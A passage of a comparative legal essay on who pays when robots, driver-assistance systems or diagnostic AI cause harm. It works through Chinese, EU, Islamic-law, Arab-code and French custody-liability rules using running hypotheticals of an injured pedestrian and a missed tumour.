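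For now, judges are to apply the existing traffic and product rules to automated and driver-assisted cars. An (2026), in *Understanding the Top Court's New Rules*, cites a commentary by the court's own officials, which says the judge first uses the ordinary traffic rules to determine what each party to the accident owes. The judge then looks at the cause to decide who should finally bear the cost, which may be the manufacturer if the vehicle was defective.

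Driver assistance had caused particular trouble because some systems switched off about a second before a crash, leaving the driver formally in charge. A person using driver assistance still counts as the driver, and Chinese criminal courts have convicted people who relied on it while drunk. But if a defect in the car combines with the driver's fault, the victim can now claim against both the driver and the maker. Each pays a share that matches their responsibility, or an equal share if the court cannot tell. On a loss of 40,000, a judge who blames the defect for 70% would order the maker to pay 28,000 and the driver 12,000. If the judge cannot separate the causes, each would pay 20,000. Because each owes only their own share, the victim may not recover the full loss if the driver has no money.

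The court set no such rule for fully automated driving, where there is no driver to share responsibility with. Zhang Li, a law school dean in Beijing, told An that the people inside might still have some duty to supervise the vehicle, but that this could be settled only with experience. A draft revision of the road traffic law, which went to the legislature in August 2026, would make the manufacturer or importer answer for traffic violations that occur while the system is driving, but it covers penalties, not compensation.

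**Legal force.** The Opinions are a policy document. Zhao explains that they do not create new law but guide every Chinese court in applying existing law, and in practice they carry great authority. The court could have issued a more formal judicial interpretation. According to the blog Supreme People's Court Monitor (2026), judicial interpretations are meant to last and are slow to draft, so a policy document suited the subject better. The drafters consulted lower courts, industry, government departments and selected scholars, but not the general public. They left out questions on which they could not agree, including whether AI-generated work can have copyright.

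Japan has also been working from its existing law. In April 2026 its Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry published the *Guide to Interpreting and Applying Civil Liability in the Use of AI*.

### The withdrawn European directive

The European Union tried to keep fault-based liability while making fault easier to prove. In September 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive, which would have applied to claims under each member state's own fault rules.

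The first would have let a court order the provider or user of a high-risk AI system to disclose evidence about it. If the defendant refused, the court would have presumed that the defendant had breached the relevant duty of care.

The other part concerned causation. Suppose the pedestrian proves that the operator skipped a safety update that the law required. The operator can reply that nobody knows why the robot swerved, and that it might have done the same with the update. This is hard to rebut when even the manufacturer cannot trace a decision through the software. Under the proposal, the pedestrian would have had to show that the operator breached its duty, that the breach was reasonably likely to have influenced the robot's behaviour, and that this behaviour caused the injury. The court could then have presumed the link between the skipped update and the swerve, and the operator would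 have had to disprove it. For systems that were not high-risk, the presumption would have applied only if the court thought the link excessively difficult to prove.

In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it withdrew it later that year. Victims in Europe who rely on fault still depend on differing national rules of proof. The directive would not have closed the gap in the robot case, though, because its presumption of causation required a breach, and the careful operator had not committed one.

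### Careful people and uncompensated victims

In the robot case, the pedestrian has to pay the 40,000 bill under the fault articles of all five codes. Under a presumption of fault, the operator would have to open its files, but it could use them to show that it was not at fault.

The pedestrian in China might have a better claim outside the fault rule. Chinese traffic law generally makes the motor vehicle's side compensate a blameless pedestrian, even if the driver did nothing wrong, but a court would first have to decide whether a delivery robot on a pavement is a motor vehicle. The Opinions also keep product liability for physical AI products. In Legal Daily's *Rule Translation* (2026), the law professor Sun Haoliang approves of treating these products differently from generative AI because they can injure people directly. But under product liability the pedestrian would have to show a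 defect, and a single unexplained swerve may not be enough.

A judge who sympathises with the pedestrian could also raise the standard of care, perhaps by holding that a reasonable operator would not send robots out at rush hour, or would have someone watching each one. This is legitimate, and standards should probably rise as firms learn how their machines fail. But if a judge finds fault after every accident, whatever the operator did, the operator is paying for the risk, even though the judge calls it wrongdoing.

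The diagnosis case is harder because the doctor made a decision. Under Chinese law, courts compare a doctor's care with the medical standard of the time. They presume that the hospital was at fault if it broke the rules on treatment, or withheld or falsified the patient's records. A hospital with complete records and an approved system would escape the presumption, and the patient would have to argue that a reasonable doctor would have looked at the scan again.

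Liu Ruishuang (2025), in *How AI Affects the Basis of Liability for Medical Harm*, thinks the existing rules work as long as the system does not displace the doctor or change what causes the harm. If a highly autonomous system does either, he expects the rules to fit badly and upset the balance between doctors and patients. He proposes statutory compliance duties for operators of medical AI and a "reasonable AI" standard for the AI itself. Like Teubner's test of machine misbehaviour, this standard would let a patient succeed without proving that a person was careless. Applying it would require someone to set an acceptable error rate, such as how many tumours an AI may miss.

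The ordinary standard will also change as the systems improve. If a hospital's system finds more tumours than its doctors do, a reasonable doctor will usually follow it, and one who wrongly overrules it may be at fault. A patient whose tumour the system misses would then have a weaker claim against a doctor who followed it, because the doctor did what a careful doctor should.

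## Direct and indirect causes in Islamic law

Muslim jurists establish who destroyed the property before they ask whether the defendant was careful, and some of those who destroy property are liable however careful they were.

### Daman for destruction

*Daman* is the obligation to compensate for a loss. It applies to thieves and to anyone who destroys another person's property, an act jurists call *itlaf*. The destroyer must replace the property with something similar or pay its value.

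In direct causation (*mubashara*), a person destroys something by his own act, with nothing in between. In indirect causation (*tasabbub*), he does something that leads to the destruction through a further event. Article 888 of the Majalla gives the example of someone who cuts the cord of a hanging lamp, so that the lamp falls and breaks. He destroys the cord directly and the lamp indirectly.

A person who directly causes a loss must pay for it whatever his state of mind. Article 92 makes the person who performs an act liable for the resulting loss "even though not intentionally", and article 912 repeats this for the destruction of property. Under article 913, someone who slips and falls onto another person's goods must pay for them. *İslam Haksız Fiil Hukukunda Kusursuz Sorumluluk* (Mohamed 2021), a Turkish translation of an article from 2000, adds the case of a sleeper, who must pay for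 what he destroys as if he had been awake. If a customer faints in a shop and smashes a vase worth 500, he owes 500. Under section 823 of the German code, he would owe nothing unless he had been careless, perhaps by going out when he already felt ill.

Al-Hiari, Fayyad and colleagues (2026), in *Objective Liability in the Jordanian Civil Code and Islamic Jurisprudence*, use the official memorandum on Jordan's code to explain why jurists treat direct and indirect acts differently. A direct act accounts for the damage by itself, so jurists look for nothing further. An indirect act only makes the damage possible, and another event has to follow, so jurists look for an additional reason before they hold the first person liable for the loss.

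A person who directly causes damage owes nothing if he acted within a right or with permission. Under article 919, for example, a man who pulls down a house to stop a fire from spreading owes the owner nothing if the authorities ordered it, but must pay if he acted on his own initiative.

All these articles concern property, so they would cover the pedestrian's broken phone. Classical jurists had separate rules for bodily injury. The codes of Jordan and the Emirates apply the distinction between direct and indirect causes to both property damage and bodily injury, so in those countries it can also determine who pays the 40,000 in medical costs.

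### When an indirect cause pays

Under article 922, a person whose act leads to the loss of another's property must compensate the owner, for example if he opens a cage and the bird flies away. Article 924 limits this to acts done without justification, since people would otherwise have to pay for almost any consequence of what they do. It gives the example of a man who digs a well in the public highway without official permission. He must pay if somebody's animal falls in and dies, but not if he dug the well on his own land.

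The two wells may be equally deep and equally well fenced, but the man had no right to dig in the road. Jurists call this transgression (*ta'addi*), which means acting without right or beyond what is permitted. It overlaps with carelessness, but a very careful man can still commit it by digging where he has no right to. Article 927 extends the rule to anything a person places in the highway without permission, such as a pile of wood. The firm that runs the delivery robot could therefore be liable for operating without a permit, even if it maintained the robot perfectly.

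Article 93 seems to contradict this. Its English translation exempts a person who causes harm indirectly from liability "unless he has acted intentionally". The man who dug up the highway did not intend to kill an animal, so he would owe nothing under article 93, but he must pay under article 924.

Most jurists resolve this by reading "intentionally" (*ta'ammud*) as "wrongfully" (*ta'addi*). Mohamed cites four Hanafi writers, from al-Sarakhsi in the eleventh century to Ibn Abidin in the nineteenth, who all state the rule in terms of transgression. They reason that anyone who sets out to cause harm is already acting wrongly, so transgression includes intent. Emrah Gökmen, who translated the article into Turkish, adds in a note that jurists judged the act and not the person's inner will, so he would call this liability "objective".

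Other commentators, including Ali Haydar and Salim Baz, list intent and transgression as separate conditions. If liability for indirect harm required both, the man who dug up the highway might escape it, unless it is enough that he meant to dig. Under Article 923, intent can sometimes decide liability by making an act wrongful. When an animal takes fright at a hunter's shot, runs off and is killed, the hunter owes nothing if he was only hunting, but he pays if he fired to frighten it.

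The schools also differ on how much a landowner may do on his own land. According to Mohamed, Hanbali jurists do not hold a man liable if he waters his field in the usual way and some of the water reaches his neighbour, but they do if he floods it. Maliki jurists would intervene earlier, stopping him from using the water if he knows it will run next door. A man who lights a fire on his own land while the wind is blowing is liable for what it burns next door, but not if the wind rises only after he lights it. A similar distinction could apply between an operator who sends robots out on ice and one caught by a sudden frost.

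### When both are present

Suppose one man digs a well in the highway without permission and another drives somebody's animal into it. Under article 90 the second man pays and the digger, though also in the wrong, owes nothing. Under the general rule in article 925, when a "voluntary act" comes between the first person's act and the loss, the person who committed the voluntary act is liable.

This rule is simple to apply but can be hard on the owner of the animal. If the second man has no money, the owner gets nothing, because he has no claim against the digger under the Majalla.

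In Iranian law, which draws on Shia jurisprudence, Article 332 of the civil code holds the direct cause liable unless the indirect cause is "stronger", so that people would ordinarily attribute the loss to him. *The Principle of Causation in Civil Liability*, by Setayeshpur, Nekounam and Barzegarsaray, lists duress and deception among the factors that can make him stronger. It also reports a 1999 meeting of Tehran judges at which the majority favoured calling in an expert if ordinary usage gave no answer, and holding the indirect cause liable if the expert gave him the larger share of the fault.

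Some Shia jurists went further and held both people liable. If one man leaves a door open and another steals what is inside, the owner may claim from either of them. The jurist al-Maraghi doubted that the two categories had any special status, because no sacred text ranks one above the other. He thought the judge should work out whom people would call the destroyer, which might be the direct cause, the indirect cause or both. That approach suits machines better than the Majalla's, because a court could hold a manufacturer liable without first deciding whether a robot can be a direct cause.

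### The distinction in the Jordanian and Emirati codes

Jordan's 1976 code does not use the word "fault" in its articles on harm. Article 256 requires anyone who harms another, even a person who lacks discernment, to compensate the victim. Under article 257, direct harm creates liability "without any additional condition", while indirect harm does so only if there is transgression, intent, or an act "conducive to the harm". When there is both a direct and an indirect cause, article 258 attributes the result to the direct one.

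Jordanian lawyers do not fully agree on what this means. Most scholars think liability is based on harm, but Al-Hiari and colleagues cite several judgments in which the Court of Cassation relied on fault instead.

The third condition, that the act be conducive to harm, is not in the Majalla. Many scholars find it redundant, since every claim requires a link between the act and the harm, but Al-Hiari and colleagues think the legislature meant it to add something. On their reading, someone who indirectly causes harm must pay compensation, even without transgression or intent, if the harm was an inevitable consequence of his act. They suggest that judges apply this rule to damage caused by AI until there is a special statute.

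Whether it would help the pedestrian depends on what counts as the act. Suppose a robot swerves dangerously once in every 10,000 trips, and the operator's fleet makes 50,000 trips a year. Any single trip is almost certain to be harmless, so sending out one robot does not inevitably lead to harm. But the operator can expect about five dangerous swerves a year, and the chance of at least one is above 99%. If the act is running the fleet, harm is nearly inevitable. The five-author paper does not discuss this, and a judge could reasonably choose either definition. The paper also proposes a new article 257 that would require only that an act be "likely to lead to harm", which would make the pedestrian's claim easier.

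Articles 283 and 284 of the 1985 Emirati code set out the same rules in nearly the same words. Those article numbers no longer apply to accidents on or after 1 June 2026. ATB Legal's *New UAE Civil Code* (2026), a law firm's schedule of changes, describes a full redraft that renumbered the code and cut it from 1,528 articles to 1,422.

The distinction between direct and indirect causes has probably survived the reform. Chambers' overview, *UAE Civil Transactions Law*, finds that the new code keeps many established principles. The overview's list of the most significant changes includes disclosure before a contract, force majeure and the assessment of compensation, but not this distinction. This is weak evidence, since such a list can leave things out. Harding considers most of the changes legally minor but warns that English translations hide some of them, so a lawyer with a robot case in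 Dubai would need to compare the old and new Arabic wording. If the wording has become vaguer, Emirati judges could still apply the distinction, because they must interpret legislation in the light of Islamic jurisprudence.

### The machine as a tool

The Majalla's examples involve people, animals, wind and falling objects. A robot that picks its own path is none of these, and scholars classify it in different ways.

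*Liability for Artificial Intelligence Damages in Islamic Jurisprudence and Iraqi Law* (Mahmoud and Obaid, 2025) lists three ways to classify an autonomous system. The system may be a tool like a hammer or a car, an indirect cause like a man who digs a pit, or an agent without discernment whose principal answers for it. The published text still contains a chatbot's offer to move on to the next chapter, so it is a better guide to the available options than to what jurists think. Mahmoud and Obaid do describe the tool classification as the prevailing view, though, and Qism Allah Ahmad took the same view at Doha.

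If the robot is a tool, its operator is the direct cause, just as an archer is the direct cause when his arrow kills a horse. Under article 92, the operator would have to pay the pedestrian the whole 40,000, however careful it had been.

The reading depends on the robot's swerve being the operator's own act, with nothing in between. There is some support for this. Al-Hiari and colleagues describe harm as direct when the destructive instrument touches the thing it destroys, and the robot did hit the pedestrian. The user also doesn't have to control the instrument perfectly. Under Article 926, a blacksmith must pay when sparks from his shop set fire to a passer-by's clothes, even though he doesn't aim them.

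An archer chooses the target and the moment, and the arrow cannot change course. The robot's operator chose only a street and an hour, and the program determined the swerve. That looks more like cutting the cord of a lamp, an indirect cause, than like breaking the lamp with a stick, a direct one. The archer comparison fits a robot that an employee steers by remote control much better.

Several scholars who call AI a tool make its user liable only for fault, although the user of a tool would be a direct cause and so liable even without fault. Shauqi Allam would make the user pay for carelessness, and Mahmoud and Obaid hold the user of a tool liable if the harm came from negligence or an error of control. They may regard the user as an indirect cause, or they may have borrowed the fault rule from the civil codes. In either case, a careful operator would owe nothing, and calling AI a tool would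 make no difference to liability.

### The machine as an intervening actor

The opposite approach treats the robot as having acted. The operator who sent it out resembles the man who dug the well, and the robot resembles the one who drove the animal in. As the direct cause, the robot should pay, but it has no *dhimma*, the capacity to hold debts, so liability goes back to the operator if he was in the wrong.

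Mahmoud and Obaid apply roughly this reasoning to systems that learn. When a program makes a harmful decision that nobody wrote into it, they trace the harm to the person who left it to learn and decide, and hold him responsible if he did not take enough precautions. Al-Khadir Abd al-Baqi Muhammad took a similar position at Doha when he called AI a technical cause.

Article 925 poses a problem for this argument. If the program's choice is a "voluntary act", the article makes the author of that act liable and provides nothing further. A digger does not become liable because the man who drove the animal in cannot pay. Likewise, the robot's inability to pay does not by itself make the operator liable, so the pedestrian would receive nothing.

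But the program's choice probably isn't a voluntary act. Article 925 explains the phrase as a case where "some other person" directly destroys the thing, and a program is not a person. The cage example supports this reading, because the man who opened the door pays even though the bird flew away on its own. If the bird's flight doesn't relieve him, a robot's swerve probably shouldn't relieve the operator.

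The swerve was unexpected, unlike a bird's escape from an open cage, but that difference concerns foresight, not whether the robot is an actor. The Majalla already allows for unforeseen outcomes. The hunter whose shot unexpectedly scared an animal to its death owed nothing because his own act was innocent, and no jurist needed to hold the animal responsible instead.

It makes more sense to treat the operator as an ordinary indirect cause, with the swerve as the further event, than to treat the robot as an actor. The pedestrian then has to show that the operator transgressed, which is possible on various grounds. If the city has not allowed robots on the pavement, the operator pays under article 927 even if it maintained the robot perfectly. If the operator has a permit but skipped a safety update, it has probably gone beyond what the permit allows.

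A careful operator with a permit is harder to hold liable, but not immune. Under article 926, everyone may use the highway, subject to the safety of others, and must pay for harm that could have been avoided. Jordan's code has a similar rule in article 292. The pedestrian could argue that an employee walking beside the robot would have prevented the injury. The operator would reply that the city permitted robots so that nobody would have to walk beside them. If the operator wins that argument, the pedestrian pays the 40,000, as under the fault rule.

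The answer changes if a person causes the swerve, for instance by hacking into the robot. That is a voluntary act by any definition, so the hacker is liable. In *Autonomous Vehicles and Tortious Liability*, Omoola (2018) notes a comparable rule that whoever provokes an animal into doing harm is liable for it. If the police never find the hacker, the Majalla leaves the victim without a claim, unless the operator's poor security counts as a separate wrong. Iranian judges could perhaps treat the operator as the stronger cause if it had left the system unsecured.

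### Several causes together

A robot's swerve may result from the operator's schedule, the manufacturer's brakes and the developer's software. Laldin's layers of responsibility would cover all three firms. Omoola also thinks an owner, a borrower or a manufacturer could be liable, depending on the circumstances.

Article 915 of the Majalla is a small precedent for dividing a loss. If one man takes hold of another's clothes and the owner pulls away and tears them, the first man pays half their value. Setayeshpur and colleagues describe how Iranian and French lawyers deal with larger groups of causes. One theory treats every necessary cause as equal and lets the victim claim the whole loss from any of them. Another picks the cause nearest in time. A third counts only causes that normally lead to such harm. Setayeshpur and colleagues think no single theory works for every case. They approve of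 sharing liability but object to equal shares when the causes contributed unequally.

Suppose the operator skipped an update, the developer released software with a known flaw, and the manufacturer fitted weak brakes. If they split the 40,000 equally, each pays about 13,333. If an expert puts their contributions at 60%, 30% and 10%, the operator pays 24,000, the developer 12,000 and the manufacturer 4,000. Equal shares may remain attractive because few experts could justify such precise figures when the cause is a decision inside a program that nobody can fully trace.

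The three firms are all indirect causes, so each owes a share of the loss only if it acted wrongfully. In the original robot case none of them did, so there would be no liability to share. Sharing the loss also fits badly with the idea of the robot as a tool. If the operator is the direct cause, article 90 puts the whole loss on it and none on the other two firms. A court that wanted both direct and shared liability would have to follow the Shia jurists who hold direct and indirect causes liable together.

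### Giving orders to an AI agent

Article 89 makes the person who commits an act responsible for it, not the person who ordered it, unless that person compelled him. If a shopkeeper tells his assistant to smash a rival's window and the assistant does so, the assistant pays for the damage. This rule is reasonable between adults because the assistant could have refused, and he cannot use the order as a defence, since article 95 makes any order to interfere with someone else's property void.

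The same rule would produce an absurd result for AI agents, because anyone could avoid liability by having a program cause the harm. If a trader told his AI agent to delete a client's files and the agent counted as the doer, the trader would owe nothing because he only gave the order, and the agent would have no property to pay with.

It is simpler to say that article 89 applies only between people than to argue that the trader compelled the agent. The client then claims against the trader under the ordinary rules on direct and indirect causes. The compulsion argument doesn't really work, because jurists think of compulsion as overpowering someone's will, usually with a serious threat, and a program has no will.

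Which of those rules applies may depend on how specific the order was. A trader who tells the agent to delete the client's files has destroyed them directly, using the agent as a tool. If he only tells it to free up storage and it deletes the client's files, the agent's choice of files comes between his order and the loss, so the client has to show transgression, for example by proving that the trader gave the agent access to files he had no right to expose. This gives people an incentive to issue vague instructions, which courts could counter by treating a vague order to a powerful agent as a transgression in itself.

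### The unwanted order and the missed tumour

In the order case, whether the trader must accept the 1,000 units is a matter of contract. If he does not have to, the supplier may still want to recover the money spent on packing and shipping, say 2,000.

The rules on destruction do little to help the supplier. Nobody destroyed his property, and he shipped the goods voluntarily. Even if a court accepts the wasted 2,000 as a loss, the trader is at most an indirect cause, and his instruction was clear. The supplier has a better argument in Iranian law, where deception can make an indirect cause stronger than the direct one, because he acted on an order that looked genuine. But the trader did not mean to deceive anyone. The supplier's chances would improve if the agent had already made a similar mistake and the trader had kept using it.

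The diagnosis case at first looks like the case of the man who drives the animal into the well. The system made an error, the doctor then made her own decision, and under article 925 the person who performed the last voluntary act is liable. On that view, the doctor would pay for the system's mistake, and the hospital and the developer would owe nothing.

However, the doctor is an indirect cause, because she failed to start a treatment and the tumour did the damage. According to Iranian scholars whom Setayeshpur and colleagues cite, direct destruction always requires a positive act, while indirect causation can also consist of an omission. The hospital and the developer are indirect causes too. None of the three displaces the others, and the patient can claim against any who acted wrongfully, for example a hospital that used the system on a kind of scan it was not approved for. Mahmoud and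 Obaid would be more generous to the patient and hold the institution in charge of a medical system liable for a fatal misdiagnosis, as if a human doctor had made it.

The result is different if the system reports a tumour that isn't there and a surgeon removes healthy tissue. She caused the harm directly, so she owes compensation without any proof of carelessness unless the patient's consent covers what she did. She would argue that he consented to the operation, and he would answer that he consented only to the removal of a tumour. If he is right, a doctor who acts on a false alarm is easier to sue than one who trusts a false all-clear, although both relied on the same system and were equally careful.

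## Custody of things in French law

A French court could decide the robot case by asking who had custody of the robot, without asking whether the operator was careless or whether the swerve counts as the operator's act. Under the first paragraph of article 1242 of the French Civil Code, people are liable for damage caused by their own acts, by persons they answer for and by things in their custody. French judges used the words about things in custody to create a general strict liability, which is a duty to compensate without proof of wrongful behaviour.

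### How a clause became a rule

Wagner (2012), in *Custodian's Liability*, explains that the drafters of 1804 meant the clause only to introduce the next two articles, on animals and collapsing buildings. Anyone hurt by anything else had to prove fault, which became harder as machines spread. When a boiler burst, for example, an injured worker could seldom show what the employer had done wrong.

In 1896 the Cour de cassation, France's highest civil court, heard a claim about a mechanic who died when a towboat's boiler exploded. Nobody could show that his employer was at fault. The court treated the Civil Code's clause on things in a person's custody as a separate ground for a claim and presumed the employer's fault. Delebecque, in *La responsabilité du fait des choses*, a university course, connects this change with two professors, Saleilles and Josserand, who wanted owners to answer for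 their things even without fault. Parliament gave injured workers their own compensation scheme in 1898, but other victims could still use the clause.

In its 1930 Jand'heur decision, which concerned a lorry that had seriously injured a pedestrian, the Cour de cassation stopped accepting proof of care as a defence. To avoid liability, a custodian then had to prove that the harm came from an external cause for which he was not responsible.

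In the Franck case of 1941, the court defined custody as the use, direction and control of a thing. A thief had stolen a car from a doctor, Franck, and run a man over. The court held that Franck was not the car's custodian because he no longer had it and so could not supervise it.

### What the victim must show

The victim must show that a thing caused the damage and that the defendant had custody of it. French courts interpret "thing" very broadly and have even applied the rule to the floor of a flat. Some scholars wanted to limit the rule to dangerous things, or to treat things guided by a human hand differently, but the courts rejected both proposals.

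The thing must also have played an active role in the harm. Judges presume this when a moving thing hits somebody. If the thing was not moving, the victim generally has to show that its position or condition was abnormal. Delebecque describes a case in which a customer tripped over a low concrete wall in a supermarket car park. The customer lost because the wall was in good condition and its white paint stood out against the dark tarmac. In a 2023 case, a seven-year-old fell from the fifth floor of a building and hit the end of a banister, where a metal rod was exposed because nobody had replaced the ball that used to cover it. The association of flat owners was liable, although the banister had not made the child fall.

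A custodian avoids all liability by proving force majeure, an external event that he could neither foresee nor avoid. French courts apply this test strictly. A passenger was once hurt trying to climb back onto a departing train, and the railway could not rely on force majeure because passengers often do this and staff on the platform could have stopped him. His fault only reduced his compensation. In *Desmares v. Charles* (1982), the Cour de cassation had refused even to reduce compensation unless the victim's conduct amounted to force majeure, but it later abandoned that position. Since 2010 a custodian cannot argue that the victim accepted the risk.

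Where a special statute covers an accident, as with road traffic and defective products, the victim normally has to use that statute instead of Article 1242.

### Owners and custodians

Courts presume that the owner is the custodian, but the owner can try to prove that custody had passed to someone else. Denizot (2026), in *La responsabilidad del propietario por el hecho de sus cosas*, argues that this proof now fails so often that French courts contradict the Franck decision while still citing it. In one of her examples, an eleven-year-old boy visiting his mother's friends found an air pistol in their basement and hurt himself with it. The court held that the owners, who were upstairs, still had custody even though the boy was holding the pistol. In another case, a man fell off a ladder he had just bought for a woman, to hang curtains in her house. The court held that she was the custodian,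 although she had never touched the ladder.

Denizot thinks these results are right, because somebody has to insure the thing and the owner is the obvious person to do it. She quotes the law professor Geneviève Viney, who saw custody mainly as a way of naming the person who must buy the insurance. Denizot is less happy with the system as a whole, because an owner hurt by his own lawnmower gets nothing unless he has bought an extra policy. This gives well-informed French people a reason to use their neighbours' things instead of their own.

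### Structure and behaviour

In January 1956 the Cour de cassation considered an oxygen cylinder that had exploded while a carrier was delivering it. The carrier had the cylinder in his possession but could not inspect or change its contents. The court told the lower judges to find out whether he had really been able to supervise and control every part of it.

This liquid-oxygen litigation and the writing of the legal scholar Berthold Goldman led to a division of custody into structure and behaviour. The maker keeps custody of the thing's structure and answers for harm that comes from inside it, while the holder has custody of its behaviour and answers for how it is used. If the cylinder explodes because of a flaw in the metal, the maker pays, and if the carrier injures someone by dropping it, the carrier pays.

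Courts have not applied the division consistently. The Cour de cassation accepted it in 1975 for a bottle of fizzy drink and refused it in 2003 for cigarettes. Product liability now also serves much of its purpose. The Cour de cassation (2015) upheld a victim's claim against a gas company after a propane bottle exploded in a house where the stove was designed for butane. The company's arguments concerned the product rules rather than custody.

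### Whether software is a thing

Article 1242 does not say that a thing must be physical. In its guidance sheet *Comment réparer les préjudices économiques résultant de l’usage d’un système d’IA ?* (2025), the Paris Court of Appeal suggests that the article could apply to an AI system in the custody of a professional user, without distinguishing robots from pure software. The court presents the sheet, part of a series on economic loss, as provisional because there is no settled case law. Métais, a lawyer in private practice, also thinks the rule could extend to AI, but expects it to need more adaptation for systems without a physical body (*Vers une responsabilité civile « présumée » ?*, 2024).

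Belgium copied the French clause but now restricts it to tangible things. Under Article 6.16 of its new code, in force since January 2025, the custodian of such a thing is liable for damage caused by a defect in it. Members of parliament added the word "tangible" by amendment, according to *Les systèmes d'intelligence artificielle autonomes mettent-ils en crise les régimes classiques* (Meunier, 2026), a master's thesis at Liège. The article still covers a robot or a self-driving car, but not a chatbot or a program that recommends treatments.

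All software runs on a physical machine, which is enough to bring a robot's software under the rules on custody of things. The Belgian Cour de cassation once held that an ice cream dropped in a shopping centre had become part of the floor, so a woman who slipped on it could claim for a defective floor. By the same reasoning, a program can certainly be part of the robot it steers. The argument is much weaker for a chatbot, because the server may be working perfectly and only the answer is wrong.

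### Whether anyone controls a machine that steers itself

An operator could argue that nobody had direction of the robot when it swerved, so nobody had custody. Meunier develops this objection for systems that learn. The provider chooses the design and the training data, the firm that deploys the system connects it to its own data and may retrain it, and the user's requests influence its output. Each has some power over the system, but none has use, direction and control together. The system may also change after deployment without anyone intervening. *Les régimes de responsabilité à l'épreuve de l'IA*, a French practitioners' book, likewise calls the custody rule satisfactory but incomplete.

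Denizot, writing about horses and trees, offers a reply. The French word for power, *pouvoir*, can mean being able to do something or having mastered it. She argues that only the first meaning matters under strict liability, because a judge who asks how well the defendant mastered the thing is asking whether the defendant did a good job, which is a question of fault. On her reading, it is enough that the operator could send the robot out and recall it, even if the operator could not predict the swerve.

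Existing decisions support the same conclusion. Since 1984, French law has not required a custodian to understand what he is doing, and Denizot reports that children of about three can qualify. If a child that young can have custody of a stick, custody cannot depend on technical mastery. The Cour de cassation (1997) also applied the custody rule to a lift, which also has no driver, after a two-year-old was hurt in one. It overturned a judgment that had fully excused the custodian without finding the accident unforeseeable and unavoidable.

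The operator's best argument is the Franck decision, which looked at actual power over the thing. But Franck had lost his car to a thief, while an operator who chooses to run an unpredictable machine still has it. It would also be odd if buying a less predictable robot reduced the operator's liability.

### Outputs that look correct

There is little doubt about a robot's active role when it hits someone, but the active role of a system that displays a wrong answer is harder to establish. Métais points out that judges look for something abnormal in the thing, and that this is difficult to prove when the algorithm is complex and nobody can locate the error.

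The victim might not need to find the error. French judges have treated a glass partition as abnormal because it shattered when somebody walked into it, without requiring the victim to explain the weakness in the glass. A patient could similarly argue that a report of "no tumour" is abnormal in itself if the scan shows one.

This works only if the error is outside what people expect of the system. Suppose the software finds 95 of every 100 tumours, as its documentation states, and doctors working alone find 90. A miss is then part of its normal performance. The hospital could cite a case in which a boy died after falling on an iron rod that supported a shrub. The judges found the rod normal because it did what a garden stake is supposed to do. Someone suing over a missed tumour would probably have to show that the software performed worse than it should have, which is close to proving a defect.

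### Whether the developer would always pay

The Paris Court of Appeal thinks the division between structure and behaviour could help to apportion liability between the provider of an AI system and the professional who deploys it. But a robot's decisions come from the program inside it. If everything inside a robot belongs to its structure, the developer would be liable for nearly every accident, and a pedestrian's claim against the operator would usually fail.

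The division is also ambiguous. Métais describes a proposal that gives the hardware maker custody of the physical structure and the software developer custody of the behaviour, meaning the algorithm. In the oxygen case, the carrier was responsible for behaviour. So a lawyer who argues that the robot's behaviour caused the injury could be blaming either the operator or the developer.

Meunier doubts that a court could apply the division to a learning system, because nobody can tell how much of a bad output comes from the original model and how much from the data it received in use. He considers shared custody instead, in which the victim can claim the whole loss from either firm and the two firms then divide it between themselves. The idea has precedents, including a case in which French judges held a group of young smokers jointly liable as custodians of the cigarettes that had started a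 fire. Meunier worries that the developer and the operator do not have equal control, but their shares can reflect this. If the operator pays the pedestrian 40,000 and a court puts half the responsibility on the developer, the operator gets 20,000 back.

It is probably simpler to leave custody undivided and make the operator pay first. An operator can already recover from a manufacturer if the machine was defective. *Rupture de l'élastique de la nacelle d'un manège forain* (Kahn, 2026) comments on a February 2026 decision about a fairground ride that shot its gondola almost 40 metres into the air. The elastic cord broke, and the operator recovered its full payment from the producer because such a cord should obviously not break. A robot operator would find it harder to recover after one unexplained swerve and might have to bear the loss itself. But it is better placed than a passer-by to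 investigate the program and to bargain with the developer over who pays.

### The German contrast

Germany has no general rule on custody. According to Wagner, German and English law both combine fault liability with strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities. In Germany, the injured pedestrian would have to prove fault unless a special statute covered the robot.

Other countries that borrowed from the French code narrowed the rule. Belgian courts required a defect in the thing, whatever its origin, according to Pütz in *Le régime général de la responsabilité du fait des choses*. Dutch law covers only movable things that pose a special danger, and a Portuguese custodian can escape liability by disproving fault. The two main drafts of a common European law of accidents left out liability based on custody, and Wagner expects it to remain a French peculiarity in Europe. Several Arab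 codes have versions of the rule.

The case for the German approach is that merely possessing something is a poor reason to make a careful person pay, especially when the thing is as ordinary as a ladder. The French rule has an advantage with new machines, however, because a judge does not have to decide whether they are dangerous. A delivery robot moving at walking pace might not count as an abnormal danger, and German pedestrians would then have no strict liability claim unless the legislature created one.

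### The robot and the scan

In the robot case, article 1242 gives the pedestrian the full 40,000, because the robot is a thing that was moving and hit him. The operator is presumably the robot's owner and therefore its custodian. An operator that only rents the robot can still be liable, since the Cour de cassation's *Trouillaud (Mme Pierrefitte) v. Auzelle* (2000) allowed a claim against a man who had the use of a barn he did not own. An employee who watches the robot on a screen does not become its custodian, because, as Jourdain (2007) notes, nobody can be both an employee and a custodian of the same thing. The maintenance records do not help the operator. It cannot plead force majeure either, because a fault in the robot's own program is not an external event. If the pedestrian had stepped in front of the robot while reading his phone, the court might reduce the award, perhaps by a quarter,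 to 30,000.

Liability is less certain when a robot is hacked. Under the Franck decision, an operator whose robot is stolen is no longer its custodian, and a remote hijacking seems similar. But in the air-pistol case the court noted that the owners could have locked the weapon away, and a judge could similarly find that an operator could have secured its robot better. An operator with good security might successfully plead force majeure, as French railways did in 2018 when strangers attacked their passengers.

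The diagnosis case fits custody liability badly at almost every step. The hospital's software may not count as a thing, its report looked like any other, a doctor decided what to do with it, and the damage came from the tumour. More fundamentally, since 2002 French health law has generally made doctors and hospitals liable only for fault, with exceptions such as defective health products. The patient would therefore have to show carelessness or a defect, because the hospital's custody of the software would not be enough.

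A good reason not to stretch article 1242 to cover this patient is that a patient whose tumour the software missed would then receive compensation automatically, while one whose tumour a doctor missed would still have to prove fault.

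## Custody of machines in Arab civil codes

When al-Sanhuri drafted Egypt's civil code in the 1940s, French judges already applied their custody rule to almost any object, dangerous or not. He kept the rule but narrowed it. Under article 178, in Andersen's English text, whoever is responsible for "things requiring special care or for mechanical equipment" is liable for the harm they cause, unless he proves that a foreign cause beyond his control produced it.

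### Machines and things that need special care

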